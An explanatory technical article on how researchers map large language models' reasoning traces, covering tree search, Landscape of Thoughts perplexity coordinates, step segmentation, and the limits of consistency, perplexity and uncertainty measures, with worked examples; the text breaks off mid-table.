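# Visualising the reasoning paths of large language models: how the maps are made, what they reveal and where they mislead

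## What a map of a model's reasoning shows

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. Many such models now write out intermediate steps before they answer a question, and researchers have begun to draw those steps as density plots, paths, trees and graphs. They hope these pictures will show how a model reaches a right answer or where its reasoning goes wrong. What a picture can show depends a good deal on how the model produced the text.

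### From tokens to chains of thought

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text *x* of *n* tokens is therefore a product:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

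Each token becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so a wrong number in one line can carry over into the next. The model also picks each token partly at random, so it may write a different text each time it is given the same question.

A model's chain of thought is the intermediate text it writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) obtained such chains by putting a few worked examples before the question. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. With worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. When the steps came after the answer, the model did about as well as it did with no steps.

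Later models need no examples. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by trial and error, rewarding only a correct final answer and the right format. During training, its responses grew longer and came to include checks, second thoughts and attempts at other approaches, all within a single response. One reason people want to draw this kind of chain is that it returns to earlier steps.

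### Making a model branch

In an ordinary chain of reasoning, the model commits to each step as it comes. A tree search makes the model propose several next steps, scores them and extends the best. The best-known version is *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the root of the tree as the problem, each edge as one step, and each leaf as a complete solution. The designer has to decide how large a step should be, how the model proposes candidates, how to score them, and in what order to search the branches.

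In the Game of 24, for example, the player gets four numbers, say 4, 9, 10 and 13, and must reach 24 with basic arithmetic. Each step is one equation, so a solution might run 13 − 9 = 4 (leaving 4, 4 and 10), 10 − 4 = 6 (leaving 4 and 6), and 4 × 6 = 24. At each level the model proposes possible equations and rates each resulting state three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The search keeps the five best states and continues from them. This is breadth-first search, which advances all surviving branches together. Depth-first search instead follows the most promising branch to its end, or backs up if the branch looks hopeless.

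GPT-4 solved 4% of the test games with a single chain and 74% with the tree. Some of that gain comes from having more attempts, since the best of 100 ordinary chains was right in 49% of games. But about 60% of the single chains had already failed after their first step, so later steps could not have led to a correct answer.

Monte Carlo tree search spends its effort less evenly. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, applied it to reasoning steps by repeating a cycle of four phases. In the selection phase, the search walks down the existing tree from the root. At each state *s* it takes the step *a* with the largest value of

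$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(c(s,a))}}$$

Here *Q* is the expected reward from that step onwards, *N(s)* is the number of earlier visits to the state, *N(c(s,a))* is the number of visits to the resulting child state, and *w* sets how much weight rarely visited branches get. Suppose the search has visited a state ten times, going eight times to a child with *Q* = 0.6 and twice to a child with *Q* = 0.4. With *w* = 1 the scores are about 1.14 and 1.47, so the search next tries the second child, despite its lower *Q*, because it has been visited only twice.

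In the expansion stage, the model proposes several new steps from the end of the selected path. Simulation then extends the path to a finished solution, taking the candidate step with the highest immediate reward each time. Finally, back-propagation uses the rewards along the path to update *Q* for every step on it. When the search reaches its limit, it returns one path. Hao and colleagues found that the path with the highest reward in any cycle often worked best. Much of that reward comes from the model itself, for instance from the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether a step is correct. A high score in such a tree is therefore the model's estimate, which can be wrong.

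### A small trace and the words for its parts

An invented example will do for the rest of the vocabulary. Pens come in packs of 6. Mia buys 4 packs and gives 9 pens away. How many does she have left: 15, 24 or 33? A model writes:

1. Four packs of 6 make 24 pens.
2. Nine more makes 24 + 9 = 33.
3. Wait, she gave those nine away, so 24 − 9 = 15.

It then answers 15.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
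| Trace | One complete run of a model on one question, from the first step to the final answer | The three lines above and the answer 15 |
| Step | One unit of a trace, usually a sentence or a numbered item | "Four packs of 6 make 24 pens." |
| State | The question together with all steps so far | After step 2: the question and lines 1 and 2 |
| Trajectory | The sequence of positions that a trace's states occupy in some numerical space | With the latest total as the position: 24, 33, 15 |
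| Hidden state | The vector of numbers a model holds at one layer and one token position | The few thousand numbers at layer 20 for the last token of line 2 |
| Perplexity | The inverse of the average (geometric mean) probability per token that a model gives a text | Two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125 average 0.25, so the perplexity is 4 |

Low perplexity means the model assigned the text a high probability. A layer is one of the stages of computation a model runs before it predicts the next token. A mid-sized model may have 48 layers.

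### Four pictures of the same trace

One kind of map shows which answer the model favours after each step. To make it, we stop at each state and measure the probability the model assigns to each of the three options. *Landscape of Thoughts* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds its maps this way, using the perplexity of each candidate answer as its distance from the state. Another kind is made by letting the model continue from each state many times and counting how often it reaches each answer. The numbers below are invented, like the pens, but they show how much the two maps can differ.

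| State | Probability of 15 / 24 / 33 if the model answers now | Final answers in 100 continuations: 15 / 24 / 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 40% / 35% / 25% | 88 / 4 / 8 |
| After step 1 | 25% / 60% / 15% | 90 / 3 / 7 |
| After step 2 | 10% / 10% / 80% | 60 / 2 / 38 |
| After step 3 | 95% / 2% / 3% | 99 / 0 / 1 |

A trajectory drawn from the middle column moves towards 24, then towards 33, and ends at 15. One drawn from the right-hand column heads towards 15 almost throughout, and only step 2 makes that answer somewhat less likely. Both trajectories are correct. After step 1 the text already contains the number 24, so a model forced to answer at once may well give it, although the same model would normally go on to subtract.

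Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used both methods on real traces in *Thought Anchors*. Forced answering cuts the trace short and makes the model answer at once, while resampling lets it continue freely. They drew 100 samples at each sentence with each method. Resampling takes much more compute because every sample is a whole new continuation. A trace of 144 sentences, the average in their data, requires 14,400 continuations.

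A third picture tracks the hidden states. The vectors at the last token of each step, taken at a chosen layer, give three points in a space of several thousand dimensions. A projection reduces each point's coordinates to two so that it can be plotted, and a line joins the points in order. This method needs no list of candidate answers, so it can be used for open questions, but the axes have no ready meaning. A long jump from step 2 to step 3 might reflect the change from 33 to 15, or little more than the word "Wait". Researchers also build graphs from hidden states, and *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) lists that work alongside landscapes and step graphs as ways of representing a trace.

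The remaining picture is a tree of the steps. The question leads to step 1, which branches into steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is a dead end, and step 3 goes back to the 24 and subtracts. *ReasoningLens* (2026) turns written traces into trees like this, with different kinds of link for moving forward, backtracking and checking.

Such a tree is a reader's interpretation of the text, whereas a search tree records how the search generated, scored and dropped its branches. Another reader of the three lines about the pens might put step 3 under step 2, because step 3 corrects step 2. A tree also cannot show a step that combines two earlier results, because each step in a tree can have only one parent. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses directed graphs partly for that reason.

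### Why people want the pictures

A three-line trace is easy to read without a map, but the argument for maps is that developers have many traces to read. Zhou and colleagues estimate that reading one trace takes 30 seconds, so reading 100 takes 50 minutes, and developers repeat this every time they change a model. They add that different readers may summarise the same 100 traces differently, which makes it hard to draw reliable conclusions about a whole dataset.

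The 30 seconds is only an illustration, and it looks far too low for recent models. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 4,208 tokens, or perhaps 3,000 words, which would take more than ten minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Reading a hundred such traces would fill two working days.

There is little evidence on whether pictures help people. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave 18 people traces from DeepSeek-R1 in three forms: as plain text, as nested blocks and as a timeline. With either picture, participants wrote somewhat better summaries of the model's strategy (a median of 1.5 against 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 2) and reported less effort, although only the blocks had a significantly lower reported overall workload than plain text. Participants were not significantly faster with the pictures, and they were no better at judging whether the model's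 answer was correct (17 of 18 got this right with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline). The problems were easy, so there was little room to improve. The study tested only pictures of single traces, so it doesn't show whether a landscape of thousands would help.

### True to the data, true to the computation

A picture of a model's reasoning can be wrong in two separate ways. It can distort the relations in the plotted data when it reduces them to two dimensions, which is a failure of projection fidelity. The data can also poorly reflect the process that produced the model's answer, which is a failure of computational faithfulness. A reader who has checked projection fidelity can easily forget to check computational faithfulness.

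In the pens example, the total after each step (24, 33, 15) can be plotted against the step number. Each point has only two numbers, so no dimensions have to be reduced and projection fidelity is perfect. But suppose the puzzle had been in the model's training data, and the model would answer 15 even if all three steps were replaced with nonsense. The chart would still match the text exactly, but it would not show where the answer came from.

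Experiments have found written reasoning that misrepresents what drove the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the causal links between steps do not match the structure apparent in the text. Wei and colleagues had earlier called the chain of thought a window into the model's behaviour, while noting that fully characterising the computation behind an answer was an open question. The makers of the maps are mostly careful about this too. Felder and colleagues do not claim that a trace matches the model's underlying process, and Zhou and colleagues call their landscape a "behavioral diagnostic".

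The opposite failure occurs when the data are faithful to the model's computation but the map distorts them. Suppose that four hidden states are equally far from one another, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and that experiments have shown that changing any one of them changes the answer as predicted. A flat map cannot keep all six distances equal. Placing the states at the corners of a square, for example, makes the two diagonals about 41% longer than the sides. A reader will see two pairs of states that are farther apart than the others and may try to explain a difference that does not exist in the model.

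The amount of this distortion depends on the map. In the pens example, the three probabilities add up to 100%, so any two determine the third, and the whole path fits inside a triangle without loss. A question with five options needs four dimensions, and a hidden state has thousands. A better projection can reduce the distortion in those cases, but it would not improve the chart of totals, which had no distortion.

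## Collecting traces and cutting them into steps

Before plotting anything, researchers must choose the questions, how many traces to collect for each, and how much randomness to use in sampling. They must also decide where one step ends and the next begins. These choices rarely show in the finished picture, but some can change its shape.

### Questions, repeats and temperature

Zhou and colleagues draw each landscape from 50 questions picked at random from a dataset's test set, with 10 traces per question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) used 500 problems in each of three domains: competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). They had eleven models each produce five traces per problem and saved the hidden states from five layers at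 every tenth token, which filled about 3 terabytes.

Repeated traces of one question tend to resemble one another, so 500 traces from 50 questions carry less information than 500 traces from 500 questions. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how directly each trace's hidden states travel from start to finish. For one model on the programming problems, about 80% of the variation lay between problems and only 20% between runs of the same problem. A standard formula from survey sampling turns such a share into an effective sample size:

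$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of traces, *m* the number per question and *ρ* the share of variation that lies between questions. With 500 traces, 10 per question and *ρ* = 0.8, the result is about 61. If *ρ* were also 0.8 for a landscape, its 500 traces would give an average about as precise as one from 61 traces of 61 different questions. *ρ* will differ for other measures, but it is unlikely to be zero.

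Zhou and colleagues redrew one landscape with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 traces per question. Judging by eye, they saw the same clusters each time, only smoother. The test suggests that 10 traces per question are enough to show the rough shape of the map for a given set of questions, but adding traces can't show whether another 50 questions would produce the same map.

Repeated runs matter more when the aim is to estimate a quantity. For one model, Gjølbye and colleagues correlated problem difficulty with the directness of the path, after adjusting for length. The correlation was 0.51 with 30 runs per problem and averaged 0.44 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.49) with five runs drawn at random from the 30. They call five runs reasonably stable, but the whole interval lies below 0.51. Noise in one of two measures pulls a correlation towards zero, so a study with few runs will tend to understate the relationship.

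How hard the questions are for a model also determines how many right and wrong traces there are to compare. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, Zhou and colleagues report 84.4% accuracy for Llama-3.1-70B and 15.8% for Llama-3.2-1B. Out of 500 traces per model, that gives only 78 wrong ones from the larger model and 79 right ones from the smaller. The larger model's wrong traces probably come mostly from the hardest questions, so a difference between the maps of right and wrong traces may partly reflect question difficulty, unless the researcher compares traces of the same question. Some questions can't supply both kinds. When Gjølbye and colleagues ran 32 models to calibrate difficulty, 43 of the programming problems and 30 of the mathematics problems were never solved by any of them.

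Temperature controls how much repeated traces differ. It is a number *T* that reshapes the model's probabilities before the software picks a token *v*:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

A sampling temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.6 changes these to about 91% and 9%. Gjølbye and colleagues used 0.6 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, always took the most probable token. This makes a run reproducible, but it gives only one trace per question and doesn't show what else the model might have written. Zhou and colleagues give no temperature for their main runs, so it is hard to compare the spread of their points with that in other studies.

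### What the researcher can get out of the model

A tree of steps requires only the text of a trace. Resampling also requires a way to make the model continue from a given state. Answer distance requires the probability the model assigns to an answer the researcher supplies, and a hidden-state map requires the model's internal vectors. In practice, researchers need open-weight models for the last two, because anyone can download and run their parameters.

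Zhou and colleagues left out GPT-4 and Gemini because neither publicly supported the probability calculation they needed. Gjølbye and colleagues used closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, only to work out how hard each problem was from the share of correct answers. They took all their hidden states from open models run on their own machines. The models they reached through an API (a vendor's interface) returned no tags marking where thinking began and ended.

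Vendors can change what their interfaces return with any release, so anyone planning a study has to check the interface of the particular model. An interface may return probabilities only for the tokens the model wrote, but measuring answer distance requires probabilities for an answer someone else supplies. It may also return a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text, and steps cut from a summary are not states the model passed through. An open model can score a closed model's text, but the map would then show the open model's probabilities rather than the closed model's.

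### Where one step ends

*TRACES* (2026) surveys the ways of cutting up a trace and finds no agreed definition of a step. The simplest rule is to cut at full stops, as Zhou and colleagues do. This divides the pens example from the previous section into its three lines. The rule works on almost any prose, but one sentence may contain a whole calculation and another only a remark such as "Let me think".

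To test how much the cutting rule matters, Zhou and colleagues redrew an AQuA landscape using two deliberately poor rules. One over-split the traces by cutting at commas as well as full stops, and the other under-split them by merging neighbouring steps in pairs. In the pens trace, the comma rule gives five steps, one of which is just "Wait". Merging gives two steps, and the running total goes from 33 to 15 without showing the earlier 24.

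Over-splitting spread the points out more and under-splitting made them more compact, but in both cases the states still moved toward the answers. Zhou and colleagues again judged this by eye. The result supports reading the overall drift of a landscape without worrying much about exactly where the steps were cut, but it doesn't help someone looking for a single faulty step, because merging steps can remove the state they need.

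Explicit markers give cleaner boundaries. Sun and colleagues told their models to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and took the hidden state at the token just before each marker. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct about 7,500 school-level maths problems and asked it only to think step by step. It used five formats:

| Format of the answer | Share of answers | Average number of pieces |
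|---|---|---|
| "Step X:" | 64.5% | 4.6 steps |
| Paragraphs separated by a blank line | 11.2% | 5.6 paragraphs |
| Separate lines | 9.2% | 7.6 lines |
| One block of text | 8.9% | 7.7 sentences |
| Numbered list | 6.2% | 4.4 items |

This model often writes step markers without being asked, but a program that searches only for "Step" would miss more than a third of its answers. Dropping those answers would leave a sample selected by format. Keeping them would mean cutting them by other rules, so the size of a "step" would vary between traces. Asking the model for markers avoids both problems, but the map then shows how the model reasons when it has to follow a format.

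Reasoning models often write long traces with a blank line between paragraphs, and most published work cuts the traces at those blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). This method fails when a model uses single line breaks or few breaks at all. It can also separate an explanation from its equation, as *StepWiser* (2025) points out. *Reasoning Jury* therefore cuts at a blank line only if the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, which keeps more code and algebra in one piece.

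The best evidence for splitting traces into paragraphs comes from *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), which labelled each piece of a trace by the kind of reasoning it contained. Across the full set, 82.2% of paragraphs held exactly one kind. In a sample of 100 traces, splitting by sentence instead raised the share of single-kind pieces from 73.2% to 89.0%, but it also raised the average number of pieces to label or score by 63%, from 111.7 to 182.3. The overall mix of reasoning types stayed broadly similar. Direct tests of this kind are rare, as *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges while defending the paragraph rule.

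Traces may also be cut into larger steps to save computation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) limits each trace to 100 steps by merging neighbouring ones. A trace of 140 paragraphs becomes 60 single paragraphs and 40 pairs, so a step in a long trace may contain twice as much text as one in a short trace.

Other researchers look for words that signal a new move, such as "Now". *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* builds a separate word list for each model and merges pieces that are too short. On 545 traces from one model, 91.5% of the steps matched a cut made by GPT-5 Mini. Another 8.4% should have been split further, and fewer than 0.1% had been split too much. The errors were unevenly spread, with more than 10% of the steps wrong in about one trace in eight. These figures measure only agreement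 with another model's cuts.

A language model can also do all the cutting. Because it may tidy the text as it cuts, *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instructs it to produce pieces that, joined in order, reproduce the original trace exactly. A program can check whether the pieces match the trace, but not whether the boundaries make sense. *StepWiser* instead trains a model to mark its own steps as it writes. This gives fewer, more complete steps, but the training changes the model whose reasoning is being mapped.

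Gjølbye and colleagues sampled every ten tokens, regardless of sentence boundaries. They still had to decide where the reasoning stops and the answer starts. Their reasoning models mark this point with a tag. For the ordinary models, they looked for the first sign of an answer, such as the start of a code block. Changing the rule shifted the measured correlations by an average of 0.009 for the reasoning models and 0.090 for the ordinary ones, with a maximum of 0.221. Any comparison between the two groups has to allow for this difference.

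### The trap in percentages

Traces differ in length, so Zhou and colleagues place each state by its relative position in the trace and draw five maps, one for each successive 20% of states. The last 20% of a 5-step trace is a single step, often just the answer, while the last 20% of a 50-step trace is ten steps, and in most of them the model may still be working towards an answer. If both traces go into the same map, the long one also contributes ten times as many points.

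Zhou and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-1B wrote about 8 steps per trace on average and Llama-3.1-8B about 21, so the final fifth of a trace is about 1.6 steps for the smaller model and 4.3 for the larger. If every trace ends with a sentence giving the answer, those sentences make up roughly 60% of the smaller model's map of the final fifth and under 25% of the larger model's. The smaller model's points could then look more settled simply because a larger share of them come after it has stated its answer.

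In one of their examples, the question asks for a percentage, and the correct option is B, 28%. At step 11 of 13, the model works out 28%, and its state comes closer to the correct answer than at any other point. Step 12 repeats the figure, but step 13 reads "The answer is C." If step *i* of *n* sits at position *i*/*n*, all three steps fall in the last 20% of the path. The map for that bin therefore contains both the right result and the wrong final choice, but doesn't show which came first.

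Very short traces can also leave the first bin empty. Traces from Sun and colleagues' instruction-tuned model had a median of 4 steps, and the same rule places the steps of a 4-step trace at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A map of the "early" states would therefore contain only the longer traces.

Researchers can reduce the effect of trace length by counting steps back from the end. Sun and colleagues compare the move from the second-last step to the last, and the move from the last step to the answer marker, whatever the length of the trace. Researchers can also compare only traces with the same number of steps, leave out the sentence that states the answer, or give each trace the same total weight in each bin. None of these methods removes every effect of length, which also changes the shape of a path through hidden states.

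### From a search tree to trajectories

The usual way to turn a tree search's branches into the sequences a landscape requires is to start at each leaf, follow its parents back to the question, and then reverse the order. This produces one trajectory per leaf.

Suppose a search writes three steps in a row and then tries four different final steps. The conversion gives four trajectories of four states each, or 16 points, but the tree has only seven distinct states after the question. The first three states are repeated in every trajectory and account for 12 of the points. On a density plot, this shared part will look four times as dark, as if four attempts had independently arrived at the same place, even though the model wrote those steps only once.

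The copies also distort any statistics. An error bar that treats the 12 points as independent will be half as wide as one based on three, and even those three belong to a single line of reasoning. If the second step contains a mistake that no later step repairs, all four trajectories end in a wrong answer. These shouldn't count as four separate failures, because they all come from the same mistake.

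Plotting each distinct state once corrects the density. Weighting each copy by one divided by the number of leaves below it, here a quarter, has the same effect. To get error bars, a researcher can draw whole questions at random with replacement, keep every trace from each, recalculate the result and repeat many times. This also accounts for the similarity between ordinary traces of the same question.

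When a model's reasoning comes from a tree search, researchers must also choose which branches to include. A search that keeps only its five best states at each level leaves many others unfinished. Plotting only the completed solutions would hide what the search rejected and make its reasoning look more direct than it was. With Monte Carlo tree search, a researcher could plot the one path the search returns or every path it tried. Plotting every path would give far more overlap near the root. Zhou and colleagues compare landscapes from single chains with landscapes from both kinds of search, but they don't explain how they turned the trees into trajectories. Some of the difference in density between those landscapes could therefore come from the conversion.

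## Placing each step by its distance to the possible answers

Landscape of Thoughts, which Zhou and colleagues released in March 2025 and published in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, uses the options of a multiple-choice question as reference points. A state's position depends on its distances to those options.

### From text to a list of distances

To place a state, the software appends each option to it in turn and reads off the probability the model gives to the option's tokens. The model that wrote the trace also does this scoring, and it writes nothing new in the process. For a state *s* and an option *c* that is |*c*| tokens long, the distance is the perplexity of the option given the state:

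$$d(s,c) = p(c \mid s)^{-1/|c|}$$

Here *p(c|s)* is the product of the probabilities of the option's tokens, each given the state and the tokens before it. The lowest possible distance is 1, which means the model is certain of the option. There is no upper limit.

The exponent stops long options from looking distant merely because they contain more tokens. It also means the nearest option isn't always the most probable. Suppose the model gives "Boston", a single token, a probability of 20%. It gives "Los" 10% and then "Angeles" 90%, so "Los Angeles" has a probability of 9%. The perplexities are 5 for Boston and about 3.3 for Los Angeles, so the state counts as nearer to Los Angeles, although the model is more than twice as likely to write Boston. This can't happen when every option is a single token, as short numbers often are.

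A question with *k* options gives each state *k* distances. The next step divides them by their total, so that they add up to 1:

$$f_j(s) = \frac{d(s,c_j)}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} d(s,c_m)}$$

The question about Mia's pens has the options 15, 24 and 33. If their perplexities at some state are 2, 8 and 10, dividing each by the total of 20 gives the state's coordinates, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. A smaller coordinate means the state is nearer to that option, so this state is nearest to 15.

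If each option is one token, those perplexities correspond to probabilities of 50%, 12.5% and 10%. The remaining 27.5% is the probability of everything else the model might write, such as another step. The division removes this information. Perplexities of 20, 80 and 100 would put the state in the same place, although the model would be ten times less likely to give any of the three answers there. The map therefore shows which option is most likely, but not how likely the model is to answer at that point.

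Zhou and colleagues present the division as a way to reduce the effect of larger models' sharper probabilities, which are more concentrated on a few outcomes. The division removes any factor that all the distances share, but a sharper distribution changes their ratios. For example, halving the temperature squares the perplexities of one-token options, apart from a common factor. Distances of 2, 8 and 10 become 4, 64 and 100. The coordinates then move from 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 to about 0.02, 0.38 and 0.60, so two models that rank the options identically can still have different coordinates.

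The invented probabilities used earlier for the pens trace give these coordinates:

| State | Probability of 15 / 24 / 33 | Coordinates | Nearest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 (24 pens) | 25% / 60% / 15% | 0.32 / 0.14 / 0.54 | 24 |
| After step 2 (24 + 9 = 33) | 10% / 10% / 80% | 0.47 / 0.47 / 0.06 | 33 |
| After step 3 (24 − 9 = 15) | 95% / 2% / 3% | 0.01 / 0.59 / 0.40 | 15 |

In the last row, the model assigns very low probabilities to both 24 and 33. Their probabilities differ by one percentage point, but their coordinates differ by 0.19. Perplexity varies inversely with probability, so small differences in probability between unlikely answers become large differences in position.

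### One map for many questions

A map of a whole dataset needs coordinates that mean the same thing for every question. Because the correct answer may be option B in one question and option E in another, Zhou and colleagues reorder the distances so that the first coordinate is always the distance to the correct answer.

The wrong options have no such common meaning. The third coordinate may correspond to an arithmetic slip in one question and a misread unit in another, so two traces that end near the same wrong option don't necessarily contain the same kind of mistake. Zhou and colleagues accept this limit. They describe two states from different questions as close when the model's preferences have a similar pattern, such as a strong preference for one option or a near-equal preference for two.

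The reordering relies on the answer key. A program that judges answers without the key, such as the verifier Zhou and colleagues train on these coordinates, needs the options in an order that doesn't reveal the correct one.

They also tested whether the letters attached to the options affect the map. Using Llama-3.1-8B, they swapped the labels without changing the content of the options, so that A became B. They report that the overall shape was effectively unchanged and that the curves for their summary measures almost overlapped. This suggests that a preference for a particular letter doesn't produce the pattern, at least when they average over many questions.

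Once the coordinates are in order, all the states from all the traces go into a single table. For Llama-3.1-8B on AQuA, 500 traces give roughly 10,700 rows of five numbers. A projection method called t-SNE, which a later section explains, then gives each row a position on a flat map. The last operation turns the points into smooth shading:

$$\text{density}(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v - z_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

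Here *v* is any point on the map, *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the position of state *i*, and *N* is the number of states. Each state adds a small round hill, and the map is darker where the hills overlap. The setting *σ* controls the width of the hills. A large value blends neighbouring groups, and a small one breaks the shading into separate spots.

### Landmarks that no state can reach

To show where the options are, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point, or landmark, for each option to the table before the projection. Each landmark is at distance 0 from its own option and 1/*k* from every other. With three options (*k* = 3), the landmarks are (0, 1/3, 1/3), (1/3, 0, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/3, 0).

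The entries in a landmark add up to (*k* − 1)/*k*, or 2/3 with three options, while the coordinates of a state always add up to 1. So no state can lie exactly on a landmark, however high a probability the model gives to one option. As the probability of 15 approaches 100%, with the other two options equally likely, the state approaches (0, 0.5, 0.5), which is 0.24 from the landmark for 15. If the model gives 15 a probability of 67% and the others 17% each, the state is at about (0.11, 0.44, 0.44), which is closer to the landmark, at a distance of 0.19, even though the probability of 15 is lower.

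With five options, the difference is much smaller. The certain state is 0.100 from its landmark, and the closest possible state, with 60% on that option and 10% on each of the others, is 0.089 away. A difference this small will rarely be visible in a picture. Dividing by *k* − 1 instead of *k* would remove the problem, since the landmark would then lie where the certain state does.

Unlikely options cause a bigger problem. Suppose the model gives 15 a probability of 98%, 24 a probability of 2% and 33 a probability of 0.01%. The perplexities are about 1.02, 50 and 10,000, and the coordinates are about 0.0001, 0.005 and 0.995. The model clearly favours 15, but this state is 0.74 from the landmarks for both 15 and 24 because the perplexity of 33 dominates its position.

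Such extreme values are less likely when the options are several tokens long, because perplexity averages over the tokens. If a dataset has short answers, a researcher should check the raw perplexities before drawing strong conclusions from a state's distance to a landmark.

The coordinates are also easy to read backwards. In defending the map, Zhou and colleagues say that states near a landmark have coordinates with most of their mass on that option, but under their formulas the nearest option has the smallest coordinate.

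### Whether the preference stays the same

Zhou and colleagues use three measures alongside the map. They calculate all three without the flat map, so a distorted projection can't affect them. They describe consistency as showing whether the model knows the answer before it has written all its steps. For step *i* of a trace with *n* steps, it is

$$\text{Consistency}(s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i \text{ and } s_n \text{ have the same nearest option} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

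At the last step the formula compares a state with itself, so the result is always 1. In the pens trace, the nearest options are 24, 33 and 15, so the steps score 0, 0 and 1. The average is one third, and all of it comes from the last step.

The last step of a trace always has a consistency of 1, so a trace of *n* steps can't average less than 1/*n*, and this minimum is higher for short traces. On AQuA, Zhou and colleagues report an average consistency of 0.51 for Llama-3.2-1B, which wrote about 8 steps per trace, and 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote about 21. If every trace had the average length, leaving out the last step would lower these averages to about 0.44 and 0.45, and the smaller model would no longer lead. The last step also distorts curves plotted against position in the trace, because it forces every trace to end at 1.

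How often early steps match the final option also depends on the number of options. If the nearest option at an early step were random, it would match the final one half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five.

However, consistency has an advantage over the coordinates because it depends only on which option is nearest. As Zhou and colleagues point out, making a model's probabilities uniformly sharper therefore doesn't change it.

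High consistency doesn't always mean that the reasoning is going steadily towards an answer. As a control to test whether longer chains automatically score higher, Zhou and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write random thoughts and combined them into chains of 2 to 32 thoughts, with 50 chains for each of ten AQuA questions. Longer chains did not score higher, but the scores were high throughout, from 0.66 to 0.80 for the chains they class as correct and from 0.79 to 0.92 for the incorrect ones. The averages for ordinary traces were only 0.40 to 0.51.

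The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but there is a plausible reason for the result. The wording of one option may make it more likely than the others from the start, and if the steps contain nothing relevant to the answer, that option will stay nearest throughout. A trace can therefore be highly consistent because its steps made no difference. This could be checked by scoring the options after the question alone to see whether the same one is already nearest.

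Zhou and colleagues suggest that these measures could also help detect when written reasoning justifies a choice the model had already made. This may be the case if the model strongly favours one option early on, for example in the first tenth of a trace, and keeps favouring it. They note that detecting this would require a definite threshold for each measure and a reliable set of known cases to test it on, and they have neither.

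### How predictable each step is

Step perplexity applies the formula for answer distance to the text of a step instead of an option. For step *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, which is |*t*<sub>*i*</sub>| tokens long and follows the state *s*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, it is

$$\text{PPL}(t_i) = p(t_i \mid s_{i-1})^{-1/|t_i|}$$

Perplexity measures how predictable a step's wording is, and a step can be predictable without being right. A stock opening such as "Let us think step by step" has a low perplexity because it appears often in the training data. A line containing the numbers of a particular problem is harder to predict. Zhou and colleagues use this difference to explain why step perplexity tends to rise over a trace.

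Comparing models on this measure is difficult, because each model normally scores its own text. A model with a lower average may be better at predicting text, or it may just write more predictable steps. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues had four Llama models score the same AQuA traces, all written by the 70B model:

| Model doing the scoring | Perplexity of correct traces | Perplexity of wrong traces |
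|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.68 | 1.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.56 | 1.42 |

They call this range narrow and take it as support for comparing models. The range looks wider when converted to probabilities, since a perplexity of 1.96 means an average probability of 51% per token and 1.42 means 70%. The table also shows that three of the four models had lower perplexity on wrong traces than on correct ones, so low step perplexity is a poor sign that a trace is right.

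### When low uncertainty means indecision

The remaining measure is meant to show how confident the model is about its answer. It is the entropy of the state's coordinates:

$$\text{Uncertainty}(s) = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(s)\,\ln f_j(s)$$

For the coordinates 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the three terms are about 0.23, 0.37 and 0.35, so the uncertainty is 0.94. The maximum for three options is ln 3, or 1.10, which occurs when all three are equally far away.

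Entropy measures how evenly a total is shared out. The coordinates here are distances, so low entropy means that one option accounts for most of the total distance. The model favours that option much less than the others, but it may not clearly favour any one of them. With probabilities, low entropy means that one option has most of the probability, so the model is fairly confident in its answer.

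The table below shows the difference. For the last column, the distances are first converted into shares of probability by dividing the inverse of each perplexity by the sum of the inverses.

| State | Perplexities | Coordinates | Entropy of distances | Entropy of probability shares |
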